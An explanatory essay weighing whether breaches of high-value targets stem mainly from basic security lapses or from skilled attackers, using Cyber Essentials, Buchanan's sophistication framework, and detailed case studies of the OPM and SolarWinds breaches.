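# Whether breaches of high-value targets come mostly from basic hygiene failures

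## What counts as a basic failure, and how a breach is given a cause

In a data breach, an intruder reads, copies or destroys information on an organisation's computers. High-value targets are organisations whose data or systems a capable attacker, often a state, would spend heavily to reach. After a breach, investigators and regulators often point to ordinary precautions that the victim neglected, while victims point to the attacker's skill. Which explanation is right matters to anyone setting a security budget, including AI developers. If neglected precautions explain most losses, cheap, routine work would prevent most of them, but it would prevent far fewer if the main cause is attackers' skill.

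The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has long taken the first view. Organisations reported more than 3,000 cyber breaches to it in 2023, and its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said in 2024 that many were "still neglecting the very foundations of cyber security". Its 2026 cases are similar. In August it reprimanded ACRO, the national criminal records office, over failures of patching (installing software updates) and monitoring (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Criminal Records Office After 2023 Breach*). Two months later it criticised security failings behind a 2024 theft of children's data in Wales, in which the attackers had compromised a "Password1" account (Coker, 2026, *Children's Data Stolen After Ransomware Attack Compromises 'Password1'*).

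Victims often describe their attackers as "sophisticated". Axios' *The myth of the sophisticated hacker* (2019) listed organisations that had done so within roughly a year, including the Australian Parliament, several banks, a hamburger chain and a high school with 1,200 students. Axios added that some of those hackers really were sophisticated and others were not.

One Australian breach has been described as both sophisticated and simple. In September 2022 an intruder obtained personal data on about 9.5 million customers of the telecoms company Optus. Its chief executive said at the time that "it's a sophisticated attack". EFTM later compared those words with a court filing by the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which alleges "a simple process of trial and error". According to TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures*, the authority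 says that a coding error let the intruder past the access controls on a web domain that Optus no longer needed and had left dormant for two years. ChannelNews reported in *Optus Disputes Severity Of Cyberattack* that Optus confirmed the coding error but disputes the authority's description of the attack.

### The stages of an intrusion

In an invented example, an attacker wants an engineering firm's turbine designs. The attacker writes to a payroll clerk, mentions the clerk's manager by name and attaches a "revised salary sheet" that contains harmful code. This is spear phishing, a deceptive message written for a particular person or organisation. The clerk opens the attachment, which gives the attacker control of one laptop. Security people call this step initial access.

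The laptop holds no designs, but the attacker finds an administrator's password on a shared drive and uses it to log in to other machines until one turns out to be the design server. This spread is called lateral movement. The attacker then copies the drawings into a single compressed file (collection) and sends it overnight to a rented server abroad (removal). Outbound filtering, which restricts the connections or the amount of data that may leave a network, could still have interrupted the removal.

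Attackers can also get in by logging in with a stolen password where the firm does not require multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second proof of identity besides the password. They can exploit a published flaw, which is a software vulnerability listed in a public database, usually with an update that fixes it. They can also exploit a zero-day, a vulnerability that is attacked before the software's maker has released a fix. In a supply-chain compromise, they enter through a supplier's software, service or account. Any attacker may use any of these routes, including an advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled and usually state-backed group that pursues chosen targets over long periods.

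The ICO's *Fine of nearly £1m issued against South Staffordshire Plc* (2026) describes an attack on a water company that began in September 2020, when someone opened an attachment to a phishing email. The malicious software went unnoticed for 20 months. In May 2022 the intruder moved through the network and gained domain administrator rights, the highest level of access. The company began to investigate only in July, after its computers started running badly. It later found more than 4.1 terabytes of its data on the dark web, including personal details of 633,887 people. The company had been monitoring 5% of its IT environment. The ICO called the missing measures "established, widely understood and effective controls", which is a fair summary of what people mean by the basics.

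### A list of the basics

Basic hygiene means the widely known, inexpensive controls that one would expect any competent organisation to run: prompt updates, MFA, safe settings, limited access rights and logging. To keep "basic" from meaning whatever a critic wants it to mean after the event, it helps to have a list that somebody wrote down beforehand. The UK government's certification scheme provides one. The current text, the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre, has five control areas:

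- Firewalls, which filter traffic between a network and the internet. An organisation must block unauthenticated inbound connections by default and replace default administrator passwords.
- Secure configuration. It must remove unused accounts and software, change guessable passwords and disable auto-run, the feature that starts a program without the user's say-so.
- Security update management. It must install within 14 days any update for a flaw that the vendor calls critical or high risk, or that scores 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale. Software that its maker no longer supports has to go, or to lose all contact with the internet.
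- User access control. It must use MFA wherever a service offers it, and always for cloud services. Administrators need separate accounts for administrative work, with no email or web browsing on them.
- Malware protection. It must run anti-malware software or allow only approved applications.

Ordinary organisations can evidently meet these requirements. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* reports 37,298 certificates at the standard level in the year to March 2025, though a certificate may cover only part of an organisation's network. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Cyber updates for your radar* (2026), the ICO says that getting "the basics right" requires the same five controls and a government code of practice on cyber governance.

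Whether some controls belong on the list is debatable. Cyber Essentials recommends backups but does not require them, and it leaves out the custom-built parts of web applications. It does not require logging either, although the ICO counted thin monitoring among South Staffordshire's failures. The scheme's firewall rules set no limit on how much data may leave. Logging still belongs among the basics, because without it a victim cannot notice an intruder or reconstruct what happened. Outbound filtering is more doubtful because, although the idea is old, deciding which traffic a large organisation needs takes real work.

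Inexpensive controls can still be hard to apply everywhere. An organisation has to know which systems it owns before it can update them, and old systems often do important work that nobody wants to interrupt.

### What "sophisticated" should mean

There is no comparable checklist for calling an attack "sophisticated". In the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* (2017), Ben Buchanan proposed judging sophistication by how the attackers carried out the attack. He noted that people often use the word for any attack that worked, and rejected this usage because crude attacks can succeed and elaborate ones can fail.

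The proposal starts from six technical components that David Aitel, a former operator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), set out in 2016: tool sourcing, tool usage, network communications, testing, persistence and operational security. Each ranges from cheap and simple to expensive and difficult. Persistence is the ability to stay on a machine while the victim tries to clean it. At the low end, malicious code installs itself like a normal application and disappears when the victim reinstalls the operating system; at the high end, it sits beneath the operating system, in the hardware's own software. Operational security is the ability to keep an operation secret even after part of it is discovered. A careless group uses the same tools everywhere, so investigators who find one break-in can trace the rest, while a careful group builds separate tools and infrastructure for each target.

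Buchanan adds three broader signs. The first is speed, since practised intruders move quickly from entry to their objective. The second is mistakes. The attackers who wiped computers at the Sands casino company in 2014 did less damage because they understood its network poorly. The third is the scope, or ambition, of the mission. Stuxnet ranks high on scope because the worm destroyed centrifuges over a long period while staying hidden from their operators.

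Use of a zero-day does not by itself show that an attack was sophisticated. Aitel's later post, *Exploits as Fundamental Metrics for Cyber Power* (2018), criticises outsiders who label any operation sophisticated because it includes one. The framework gives no weights or threshold, so two analysts could rank the same middling attack differently. Both would also need forensic detail that victims rarely publish. The framework is most useful for attacks at the extremes, which include Buchanan's two main examples.

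The first is the Equation group, which Buchanan thinks is quite likely a division of the NSA. The security company Kaspersky exposed the group in 2015, and its *Equation Group* (2015) called it the most advanced attacker the company had seen. The group first planted a small program to check that a victim was worth the trouble, and only then installed one of its full spying platforms. It used at least four zero-days. Its rarest tool rewrote the firmware of hard drives, the built-in software that runs them, so that the infection survived even when the owner wiped the disk and reinstalled everything. Kaspersky found only a few victims of that tool among more than 500 infections. The group was not the most advanced in every respect, since it reused enough code that one discovery led investigators to victims around the world.

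The other example is TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. It called a breach in August 2015 "sophisticated and coordinated" and another that October "significant and sustained". The October attackers used SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web page and the site passes them to its database. Both the technique and the defences against it were more than ten years old, so TalkTalk fell short even by the standards of 2015. A teenage boy had found the weakness with legitimate software and shared it online. IBTimes UK's *TalkTalk hack* quotes him as saying he was "just showing off to my mates". Courts later jailed two men, one of whom had taken customer data and told the other to sell it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Men behind TalkTalk data breach jailed*. Buchanan puts the hack at the most basic end of the framework on virtually every count.

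Victims have reasons to exaggerate how sophisticated an attack was. Capable groups have reasons to use simple tools when those are enough, so a simple method is only weak evidence that the attacker was unskilled. The method and the attacker therefore need to be assessed separately.

### Why a breach has more than one cause

Even with both terms defined, "the cause" of a breach remains ambiguous, because an intrusion usually needs several things to go wrong together. The ICO's *TalkTalk gets record £400,000 fine for failing to prevent October 2015 attack* (2016) and its timeline of the inquiry, *TalkTalk cyber attack*, together describe at least four. TalkTalk had inherited three vulnerable web pages when it bought another company's UK business in 2009, and did not know they existed. The pages accepted injected commands. The database behind them had a bug that let an attacker bypass access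 restrictions, and TalkTalk had not installed a fix that had been available for more than three and a half years. TalkTalk was also not monitoring the pages, so it missed two earlier attacks, in July and September. The October intruder reached the details of 156,959 customers. One could correctly blame the breach on the forgotten pages, the old bug, the lack of monitoring or the people who broke in.

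Lawyers test for cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for a given condition. Several conditions can pass this test at once, including both an advanced attack and a basic lapse. In a case Kaspersky describes, some participants in a scientific conference in Houston later received by post a CD of the proceedings that somebody had tampered with on the way. Auto-run started the disc's installer, which used two zero-days to gain greater control of the computer and then tried to plant Equation's software. Few groups could have prepared that disc, but if auto-run had been disabled, as Cyber Essentials now requires, the disc would have done nothing until the recipient opened a file.

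A breach can have more than one necessary cause, so the percentages of breaches involving each cause can add up to more than 100. Suppose ten breaches each needed both a skilled attacker and an unpatched server. All ten involved a basic failure and all ten involved a skilled attacker, so neither figure refutes the other.

The but-for test can also rule out every lapse as a cause. South Staffordshire had unpatched critical systems and machines running Windows Server 2003, as well as weak limits on administrator rights. If an intruder could have used any of these in place of the others, no single lapse was necessary for the breach, even though together they left the network open.

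The cause given for a breach also depends on the investigator's job. The ICO examined only whether TalkTalk had complied with data protection law, and a regulator with that remit will report on the company's failings. The Metropolitan Police looked for the culprits in a separate criminal inquiry.

### Three questions for each case

A single verdict of "basic" or "sophisticated" hides most of this. It is more informative to ask three things of every breach:

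1. What let the attacker in?
2. Which basic control, if any, would have stopped the loss?
3. Would the same attacker probably have succeeded another way?

The best chance to stop a loss may have little to do with how the attacker got in. At South Staffordshire, a phishing email let the attacker in, but tighter administrator rights or wider monitoring could have prevented the loss at any time in the following 20 months. At TalkTalk, the attacker came in through the forgotten pages, and the ICO stated that the bypass "would not have been possible" if the database bug had been fixed. It seems unlikely that the attacker would have got in another way, because the known culprits relied on a standard technique and nothing suggests that they needed TalkTalk's data more than some other company's.

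The evidence for these answers also varies in quality. Investigators can often establish from logs how an intruder entered, provided the victim kept them. They have to use engineering judgement to decide whether a control would have worked, since they are assessing a hypothetical network. The answer that deserves the least confidence is whether the attacker would have found another way in, because it is closer to a guess about the attacker's budget and patience.

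Whether the attacker had other ways in can change the judgment about what caused a breach. Disabling auto-run might well have stopped the attack from the Houston disc. But the Equation group also attacked through websites, and it had a worm that spread on USB sticks through a zero-day in Windows shortcut files, which did not depend on auto-run. With an attacker that has so many routes, the lapse explains how the intruder got in on a particular day, but correcting it would probably only have delayed the breach.

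## The US Office of Personnel Management, 2014 to 2015

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US federal government's personnel department. In 2014 it also kept the background investigations of people who had applied for federal jobs and security clearances. Applicants had to give details of their relatives, friends, finances, drug use and mental health. A foreign intelligence service could use these details to find people to recruit or blackmail. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Cyber Aware Case Study* quotes Joel Brenner, a former NSA lawyer, who called the files "crown jewel material".

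Intruders copied the files of more than 21 million people. The fullest public account is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the staff of the committee's Republican majority. The staff blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology". In sworn testimony in 2015, which the committee printed in *OPM Data Breach* (2017), OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, blamed "a very focused, aggressive perpetrator". Good evidence supports both descriptions.

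### Two intruders

On 20 March 2014 the US Computer Emergency Readiness Team (US-CERT), part of the Department of Homeland Security, told OPM that data was leaving its network. The suspicious traffic ran between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., according to CBS News. OPM let the intruder, whom the House staff called Hacker X1, stay for two months and watched, with help from US-CERT, the FBI and the NSA, to learn what X1 wanted. X1 took manuals about OPM's servers. Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, later agreed that an outsider could learn from the manuals how the system was built.

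While OPM was watching one intruder, a second, Hacker X2, logged in on 7 May 2014, according to Krebs on Security (2016), which took the date from the House report. X2 used the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for OPM. X2 then installed malware and a back door, a hidden way to return without the original login.

X1 had begun to put keyloggers on database administrators' computers and was getting close to the background files, so on 27 May OPM threw X1 out in an operation it called the "Big Bang". X2 was still in the network, which OPM thought was now clean. By 23 June the attackers had reached the mainframe that held the background investigations, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach* (2016).

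Four thefts followed from the two intrusions:

| When | What the intruders took | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| By spring 2014 | System manuals, some contractors' names and partial social security numbers, possibly more | Unknown |
| July and August 2014 | Background-investigation files | 21.5 million |
| December 2014 | Personnel records | 4.2 million |
| From 26 March 2015 | Fingerprints | 5.6 million |

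The 21.5 million consisted of 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million spouses and other members of their households. They included the 5.6 million people whose fingerprints the intruders took and probably some of the 4.2 million, so adding the figures together would count some people twice.

OPM found X2 in mid-April 2015, when X2 had been in the network for just over eleven months. Elijah Cummings, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, described the discovery in a May 2016 letter. OPM's security staff noticed an unfamiliar digital certificate in traffic to a malicious domain. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, then found malware on two servers that was contacting an outside machine. The malware was disguised as part of McAfee's antivirus software, which OPM did not use.

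### What OPM had neglected

OPM's inspector general had reported a "material weakness" in information security since 2007. At a hearing in June 2015, printed in *OPM* (2016), the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, read the inspector general's audit findings aloud year by year. The November 2014 audit found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation, the formal approval an agency gives a system after assessing its security. OPM also had no complete inventory of its servers, databases and network devices, a gap similar to TalkTalk's forgotten web pages.

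A lapsed authorisation means that nobody has recently checked whether the system is safe, though the lapse does not itself let anyone in. The inspector general had asked Archuleta to consider shutting down the 11 systems, and she replied that doing so would have stopped payments to retirees and new clearances. That is a fair reason to keep a system running, but a poor reason to leave it unassessed.

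The lack of MFA mattered more directly. Only about 1% of users had to present a smart card as well as a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-11-11, had long required MFA, and the inspector general had reported that OPM was not complying.

OPM also kept too few logs. It began recording traffic in and out of the background-investigation system only in March 2014, but House staff traced the first intrusion to July 2012. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the country will probably never know what data the intruders touched in between.

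OPM's leaders also failed to deploy Cylance security software that the agency's director of IT security operations recommended after the first intrusion, according to House staff findings reported by SecurityWeek. Dark Reading reported that OPM was already running a Cylance scanning tool, but until April 2015 it lacked the company's Protect product, which blocks malware as well as finding it. Once OPM had installed Protect on 13,000 machines, the product produced many alerts, and Cylance's president said the company found more than 2,000 pieces of malware.

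OPM's cybersecurity budget was $7 million in each fiscal year from 2013 to 2015. In 2015 that was the smallest of the 24 agencies' budgets in a table printed by House staff, below the Small Business Administration's $10 million. The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016) cautioned that more money does not necessarily buy better security, since breaches across the government had risen along with spending.

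The age of OPM's systems, which its managers cited as another difficulty, explains less than it seems to. Some systems had been in place for 30 years, but the inspector general, Patrick McFarland, testified that some of the systems the attackers broke into were new, and that OPM could do a good deal to secure its existing network without replacing it.

Repairs were slow even after the breach became a national scandal. In November 2015 the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* warned that up to 23 systems might not get a thorough security assessment because OPM had suspended the authorisation process. OPM told the committee in June 2016 that it had completed MFA for all users. Nearly a decade later, the OPM Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that OPM had strong MFA but had still not set secure configurations for all its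 systems.

### Would MFA have cut the intruder off?

In the House report's best-known finding, the staff wrote that OPM's adoption of MFA for remote logins in early 2015 "would have precluded continued access by the intruder into the OPM network". The claim resembles testimony from Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the director of US-CERT, who told the committee in June 2015 that OPM's work on MFA "had precluded continued access". ODNI drew the same lesson in its case study.

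The dates fit poorly with this finding. By early 2015 the intruders had already taken the background files and the personnel records. They began taking the fingerprints on 26 March, apparently after the new login rule was in force. In mid-April the malware on OPM's servers was still contacting its controllers. MFA may well have stopped X2 from logging in again with a stolen password, but it did not remove X2 from the network.

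MFA for remote logins checks users when they log in from outside the network. X2 had logged in that way on 7 May 2014 and had then installed a backdoor. Malware of this kind connects from inside the victim's network to a machine that the attacker controls and receives instructions over that connection, so the attacker doesn't have to log in remotely or provide a second factor.

MFA would have helped far more if it had been in place before 7 May 2014. If KeyPoint's employees had needed a second factor to reach OPM's network, the stolen password alone would not have let X2 in. OPM had had years to comply with the budget office's order. After US-CERT's warning, it had seven weeks before that login, which is a short time to equip every user but perhaps enough to restrict contractors' remote access.

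The order in which OPM introduced MFA would have mattered too, because a programme that started with OPM's own staff could have reached nearly everyone in the building and still missed the account that X2 used. According to Nextgov's *OPM to Fully Do Away with Passwords for Network Access* (2015), by October 2015 every OPM employee needed a smart card, but some outside users did not. OPM aimed to extend two-step verification to only 80% of users without cards by September 2017.

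MFA could also have helped inside the network. Archuleta testified that encryption would not have prevented the theft, because the attackers had stolen privileged users' accounts and could decrypt whatever those users could. If administrators had needed a card to log in to each important system, their stolen passwords would have been less useful and X2 would have had more trouble moving through the network. Requiring cards on all those systems is a larger job than protecting remote logins, and the finding about early 2015 does not cover it.

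Elsewhere, the House staff wrote more cautiously that basic controls and faster use of security tools, from the time OPM first learned of the threat, "could have significantly delayed, potentially prevented, or significantly mitigated the theft". The evidence supports that claim, but it gives less support to the committee's one-line summary, on its page for *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), that the breach "was preventable".

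### The case for the defence

One party's staff wrote the report, and it heavily criticized Seymour, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded before the committee began its investigation. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016), published the same day, described a "well-planned campaign" by a sophisticated adversary against OPM and its contractors. The Democrats wrote that nobody in the intelligence community had noticed the intruders and that OPM caught them with tools Seymour had deployed. Both parties' accounts of the tools can be true: OPM had bought tools that eventually found X2, but had put off installing the product that might have found X2 earlier.

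The Democrats thought the most significant failing was that the government demanded too little security of its contractors. The evidence about KeyPoint's own network supports this view. Barron-DiCamillo testified that intruders had been in it since the autumn of 2013 and had gained domain-level access, which gives wide control over a network. Investigators could not establish how they got in, because KeyPoint kept too few logs. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, denied that the company was responsible for the OPM breach and said that the employee whose credentials the attackers used had been working on an OPM system. It therefore remains unclear where the attackers stole the credentials.

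Barron-DiCamillo also defended OPM. She said that its networks in May 2014 were "not unlike other similarly situated agencies" and that there was "no silver bullet" against a sophisticated actor. The comparison is a weaker defence than it sounds, since a whole group of agencies can neglect the same basics. But it suggests that the attackers chose OPM for its files, and probably not because it was unusually easy to enter.

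House staff linked the two intrusions to groups known as Axiom and Deep Panda, which security companies have tied to China, but Chaffetz declined to name a country. The staff wrote that both attackers worked "in a similarly sophisticated manner", as the Associated Press (2016) reported. The record is mixed by Buchanan's tests. The attackers pursued chosen data for well over a year, and one of them remained in the network after an expulsion that several agencies had helped to plan. Yet they disguised malware as a product that OPM did not use, and they registered one of their domains to "Steve Rogers", the civilian name of Captain America. Traffic to that domain helped to expose them. This was a capable and patient APT, but nothing in the public record suggests that its skill was close to the Equation group's.

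### Answers to the three questions

X2 entered with a contractor's stolen password, which worked because OPM did not require a second factor. Nobody has established how X1 entered. House staff attributed this gap in the record largely to OPM's "sloppy cyber hygiene". That is a reasonable criticism of OPM's logging, but it is not evidence that X1 exploited a basic weakness, because missing logs would hide a zero-day just as well as a guessed password.

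MFA for contractors' remote logins is the clearest candidate for a basic control that would have stopped the loss, provided that OPM had introduced it before 7 May 2014. After that date, the best options were monitoring and restricting which programs could run. A list of approved applications, one of the Cyber Essentials options, might have blocked a file disguised as McAfee's. Chaffetz asked why OPM kept files on its network for people who were not under investigation. Some of those files dated from the 1980s, and some concerned applicants who never got a job. Moving them offline is on no list of basics and would not have kept X2 out, but it would have cost little and left much less to steal.

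The same attacker would very probably have got in another way. X1 was inside OPM long before anyone used the stolen KeyPoint login, and the attackers already had OPM's manuals. If the login had failed, a state-backed group that wanted these files is unlikely to have given up.

It is much less certain that the attacker would also have got the files out. X1 was after the same data and, as far as the surviving logs show, never reached it, because OPM was watching and acted in time. X2 took almost seven weeks to get from its first login to the mainframe, then spent further weeks copying. With full logs and working detection on its servers, OPM would have had a fair chance of noticing during that time. MFA alone would probably only have delayed the attacker, but the basics together might well have prevented the loss of 21.5 million files, even if a second intrusion had still occurred.

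## SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds, a software company in Austin, Texas, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor the computers on their networks. In 2020 attackers hid a back door in Orion's updates and used it to enter US government agencies and large companies. Many of the victims gave the attackers access by installing an update from a supplier they trusted, whereas the second intruder at OPM logged in with a contractor's stolen password. The US government concluded that the attackers worked for Russia.

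Opinions of the attack differ widely. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, called it "one of the most ... sophisticated hacking campaigns ever conducted" against the government and private sector. SolarWinds quoted that phrase in its own defence in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Senator Ron Wyden argued, in CyberScoop's *CISA doesn’t know how many US federal agencies use firewalls*, that properly configured firewalls, "a 1990s technology", had neutralised the malware.

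### From SolarWinds' network to its customers' email

The attackers were inside SolarWinds by January 2019. They took over an email account and used it to get into the accounts of selected staff in business and technical roles. They then used stolen employee credentials to reach the systems where SolarWinds developed Orion, according to the company's *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations*. They studied the company for at least nine months before they changed Orion.

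Programmers write source code, and an automated build system turns it into the program that customers install. The attackers planted a tool on the build system, later named SUNSPOT by investigators, that inserted the back door, called SUNBURST, into Orion during the build. They left the stored source code unchanged, since a programmer might have noticed a change there. SolarWinds then signed the program, including the back door, with the digital signature that customers use to check that software comes from its maker.

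SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) reports that the attackers did a test run in October 2019 and that the infected releases came out between March and June 2020. The attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, according to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* (2021).

SolarWinds had about 33,000 Orion customers, and up to 18,000 of them downloaded an infected version. Fewer organisations were hacked than the 18,000 that news reports often gave, because some customers never installed the download and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers. On the remaining servers, it contacted them through DNS requests, the routine lookups that turn a web name into a numerical address. The requests contained information identifying the organisation, and Palo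 Alto Networks, a security company, described how the attackers then marked some organisations for further intrusion.

SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about one in every 180 that downloaded it. In his Senate testimony, *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, Wales (2021) called the customers that downloaded it "exposed" and those that were hacked "compromised". Brandon Wales was then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the networks of US civilian agencies. CISA had confirmed nine compromised federal agencies. CyberScoop reported about 100 compromised private companies, but that figure covers the whole espionage campaign, in which the attackers also used other ways in.

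Microsoft's *Customer Guidance on Recent Nation-State Cyber Attacks* (2020) explained that the back door gave the attackers a foothold at the chosen organisations, from which they could obtain credentials with greater rights. They then targeted the systems that manage identities. In many organisations, staff log in to an identity server on their own network, and the server issues a signed token that cloud services accept as proof of who they are. An attacker who controls that server, or who steals its signing key, can forge a token in anyone's name. MFA does not stop this, because the cloud service treats the token as proof that the user has already passed every check. The attackers used forged tokens to read email in Microsoft's Office 365 cloud. Wales testified that, for many victims, the attackers' main aim seemed to be to obtain sensitive but unclassified communications.

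SolarWinds had two chances to notice the breach in 2020, when a US agency in May and a security company in October reported suspicious activity involving Orion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, later sued SolarWinds. According to its *Amended Complaint* (2024), employees recognised that the two cases were similar, but one of them told the security company that SolarWinds had seen nothing like it, then messaged a colleague: "[W]ell I just lied." SolarWinds said it had been unable to find the root cause of either report at the time.

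Another security company, FireEye, exposed the attack. According to Krebs on Security (2020), it announced a breach of its own network on 8 December 2020, five days before SolarWinds' first disclosure. On 12 December it told SolarWinds that it had found malicious code in Orion. By then the attackers had had access to SolarWinds for at least 23 months, counting from January 2019.

### Which steps took rare skill

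Tampering with the build was the hardest part. The attackers had to learn how SolarWinds assembled Orion, insert working code without breaking the product, and do it release after release without anyone at the company noticing. By Aitel and Buchanan's criteria, the operation scores very high on testing and operational security, and high on scope because one intrusion opened a route into thousands of networks.

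The attackers' restraint was just as unusual. Every network they entered increased the risk that somebody would find the back door, and they passed up more than 99% of their chances to steal. The back door was also hard to spot. Wales wrote in 2021 that CISA knew of no agency or company whose tools for detecting abnormal network behaviour would have caught it.

Later steps were easier to detect. Palo Alto Networks reported that its software stopped the attackers when they tried to run Cobalt Strike Beacon on one of its Orion servers. Beacon is a commercial tool for controlling computers remotely, popular with both professional testers and criminals. Forging tokens takes expert knowledge of identity systems, but an intruder first needs administrator rights over the right server, and gaining such rights is a common aim of lateral movement. The earliest known steps inside SolarWinds involved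 a hijacked mailbox and stolen credentials, which much less capable groups could easily have managed.

### How the attackers first got into SolarWinds

Nobody has publicly established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds, but the best lead is in the SEC's complaint. In June 2018 a SolarWinds network engineer warned that the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection for remote staff, accepted phones and laptops that SolarWinds did not manage. The engineer later explained that someone who exploited this "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleged that the attackers came in through the VPN in January 2019, using an unmanaged device and a local administrator account. It called this the earliest confirmed access but accepted that they might have entered earlier by other means.

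The attackers needed a working account to get through the VPN, and in May 2021 SolarWinds said that it did not know precisely when or how they had first got in. It named three likely routes: a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, and social engineering such as phishing. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch. MFA and limits on which devices may connect are good defences against guessed and stolen passwords, but they may do nothing against a zero-day. The first step of this famously sophisticated attack may have been very simple, but the public evidence does not settle whether it was.

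No published evidence connects the password "solarwinds123" with the SolarWinds intrusion, although many people believe because of it that the breach came from a basic hygiene failure. The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement* reports that an outside researcher warned SolarWinds in 2019 that this password protected a server from which it distributed updates. That was an embarrassing lapse for a security-minded company, but the attackers did not need access to that server to spread their code. They altered Orion on the build system, before SolarWinds signed it. A file placed only on the distribution server would have lacked a valid signature.

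SolarWinds itself lists password guessing among the likely routes, so a weak password somewhere could have let the attackers in. The password "solarwinds123" is evidence of gaps in the company's password rules and makes that possibility slightly more plausible, but it should not be listed as a cause.

### The SEC's fraud case

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of deceiving investors about the company's defences. The complaint quoted extensively from internal correspondence. An August 2019 presentation stated that "[a]ccess and privilege to critical systems / data is inappropriate". In November 2020 a security employee wrote that SolarWinds' products "are riddled and obviously have been for many years", and linked to a list of Orion's vulnerabilities.

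SolarWinds replied that the SEC had taken such remarks out of context, and in at least one case it had a point. The complaint opened with Brown's statement, from an October 2018 presentation, that the "current state of security leaves us in a very vulnerable state". According to the company's lawyers, the sentence was first written in an August 2017 budget request and repeated in the 2018 slides to show how much work SolarWinds had done since. Security staff write down weaknesses to get money and time to fix them, so an investigator who reads their messages after a breach will find warnings at almost any company, even a well-run one.

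In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let stand the claim that a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website had misdescribed its access controls and passwords. Working from the SEC's allegations, he wrote that SolarWinds had not met even elementary standards of security, as The Stack reported. He called the access-control deficiency "not only glaring" but long-standing, according to the extracts in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). At that stage of a lawsuit the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so these lines are not findings, though people sometimes cite them as such.

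Later evidence was more favourable to SolarWinds. In 2025 the two sides filed a joint statement of undisputed facts. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025), the SEC acknowledged in it that SolarWinds had assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its software for vulnerabilities, including through simulated attacks. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims for good. *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025) gives no reason except that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion".

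Serrin Turner, one of SolarWinds' lawyers, told Todd (2025), in *Litigators of the (Past) Week*, that the complaint had invented "hygiene failures that didn't actually exist". That goes too far, because the agreed facts concern practices that the Security Statement described, and SolarWinds had itself argued that the statement made no claims about its VPN or personal devices. The agreed facts therefore don't show that the VPN gap didn't exist. A company can also enforce its password rules routinely and still miss a server. The agreed facts do refute the idea that SolarWinds had pervasively neglected the basics.

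The dismissal is weaker evidence than the agreed facts, because Tannenbaum and colleagues link it partly to a change in enforcement priorities under a new administration. Even a complete victory for the SEC might not have shown which weakness the attackers used, because the court could have decided whether SolarWinds misled investors without finding that out.

### What the customers could have done

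SolarWinds' customers had no realistic way to recognise the malicious update, because it came from SolarWinds itself and carried the company's real signature. Organisations that installed updates promptly, as basic hygiene recommends, were more likely to receive the back door. Prompt patching still makes sense, since attackers exploit old flaws far more often than they poison updates, but in this case the standard basics did little to prevent the initial entry.

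Customers had a better chance of stopping the attack at the next step. The back door could do little until it received instructions from outside, which required the Orion server to connect to the internet. In February 2021 Wyden asked CISA whether a firewall in front of that server would have stopped the attack. CISA (2021) replied on 3 June, in a letter signed by Wales, that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". CISA had seen victim networks where such a firewall blocked the connection attempts and no further exploitation followed. Wales added that the measure does not work against every type of intrusion and might not be feasible for some agencies, given how they operate.

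This is unusually good evidence about a control, because different organisations ran the same infected program and only some of them had the control. By contrast, House staff's argument that basic controls might have prevented the OPM thefts was about a hypothetical network. The comparison between organisations is imperfect, because the attackers ignored most exposed organisations anyway, including many with no such firewall. But the letter describes blocked attempts as well as an absence of later harm, and it is easy to understand how the firewall stopped them.

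It is harder to say whether the control counts as basic. Wyden called it "basic cyber hygiene" and could cite official advice. The NSA recommends allowing only the traffic an organisation's work requires, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends blocking all traffic in both directions except what is wanted. CISA agreed with both, but told Wyden that imposing specific configurations on all agencies would be impractical. It also said it had no data on how many agencies had segmented their internal networks, another measure it had long recommended.

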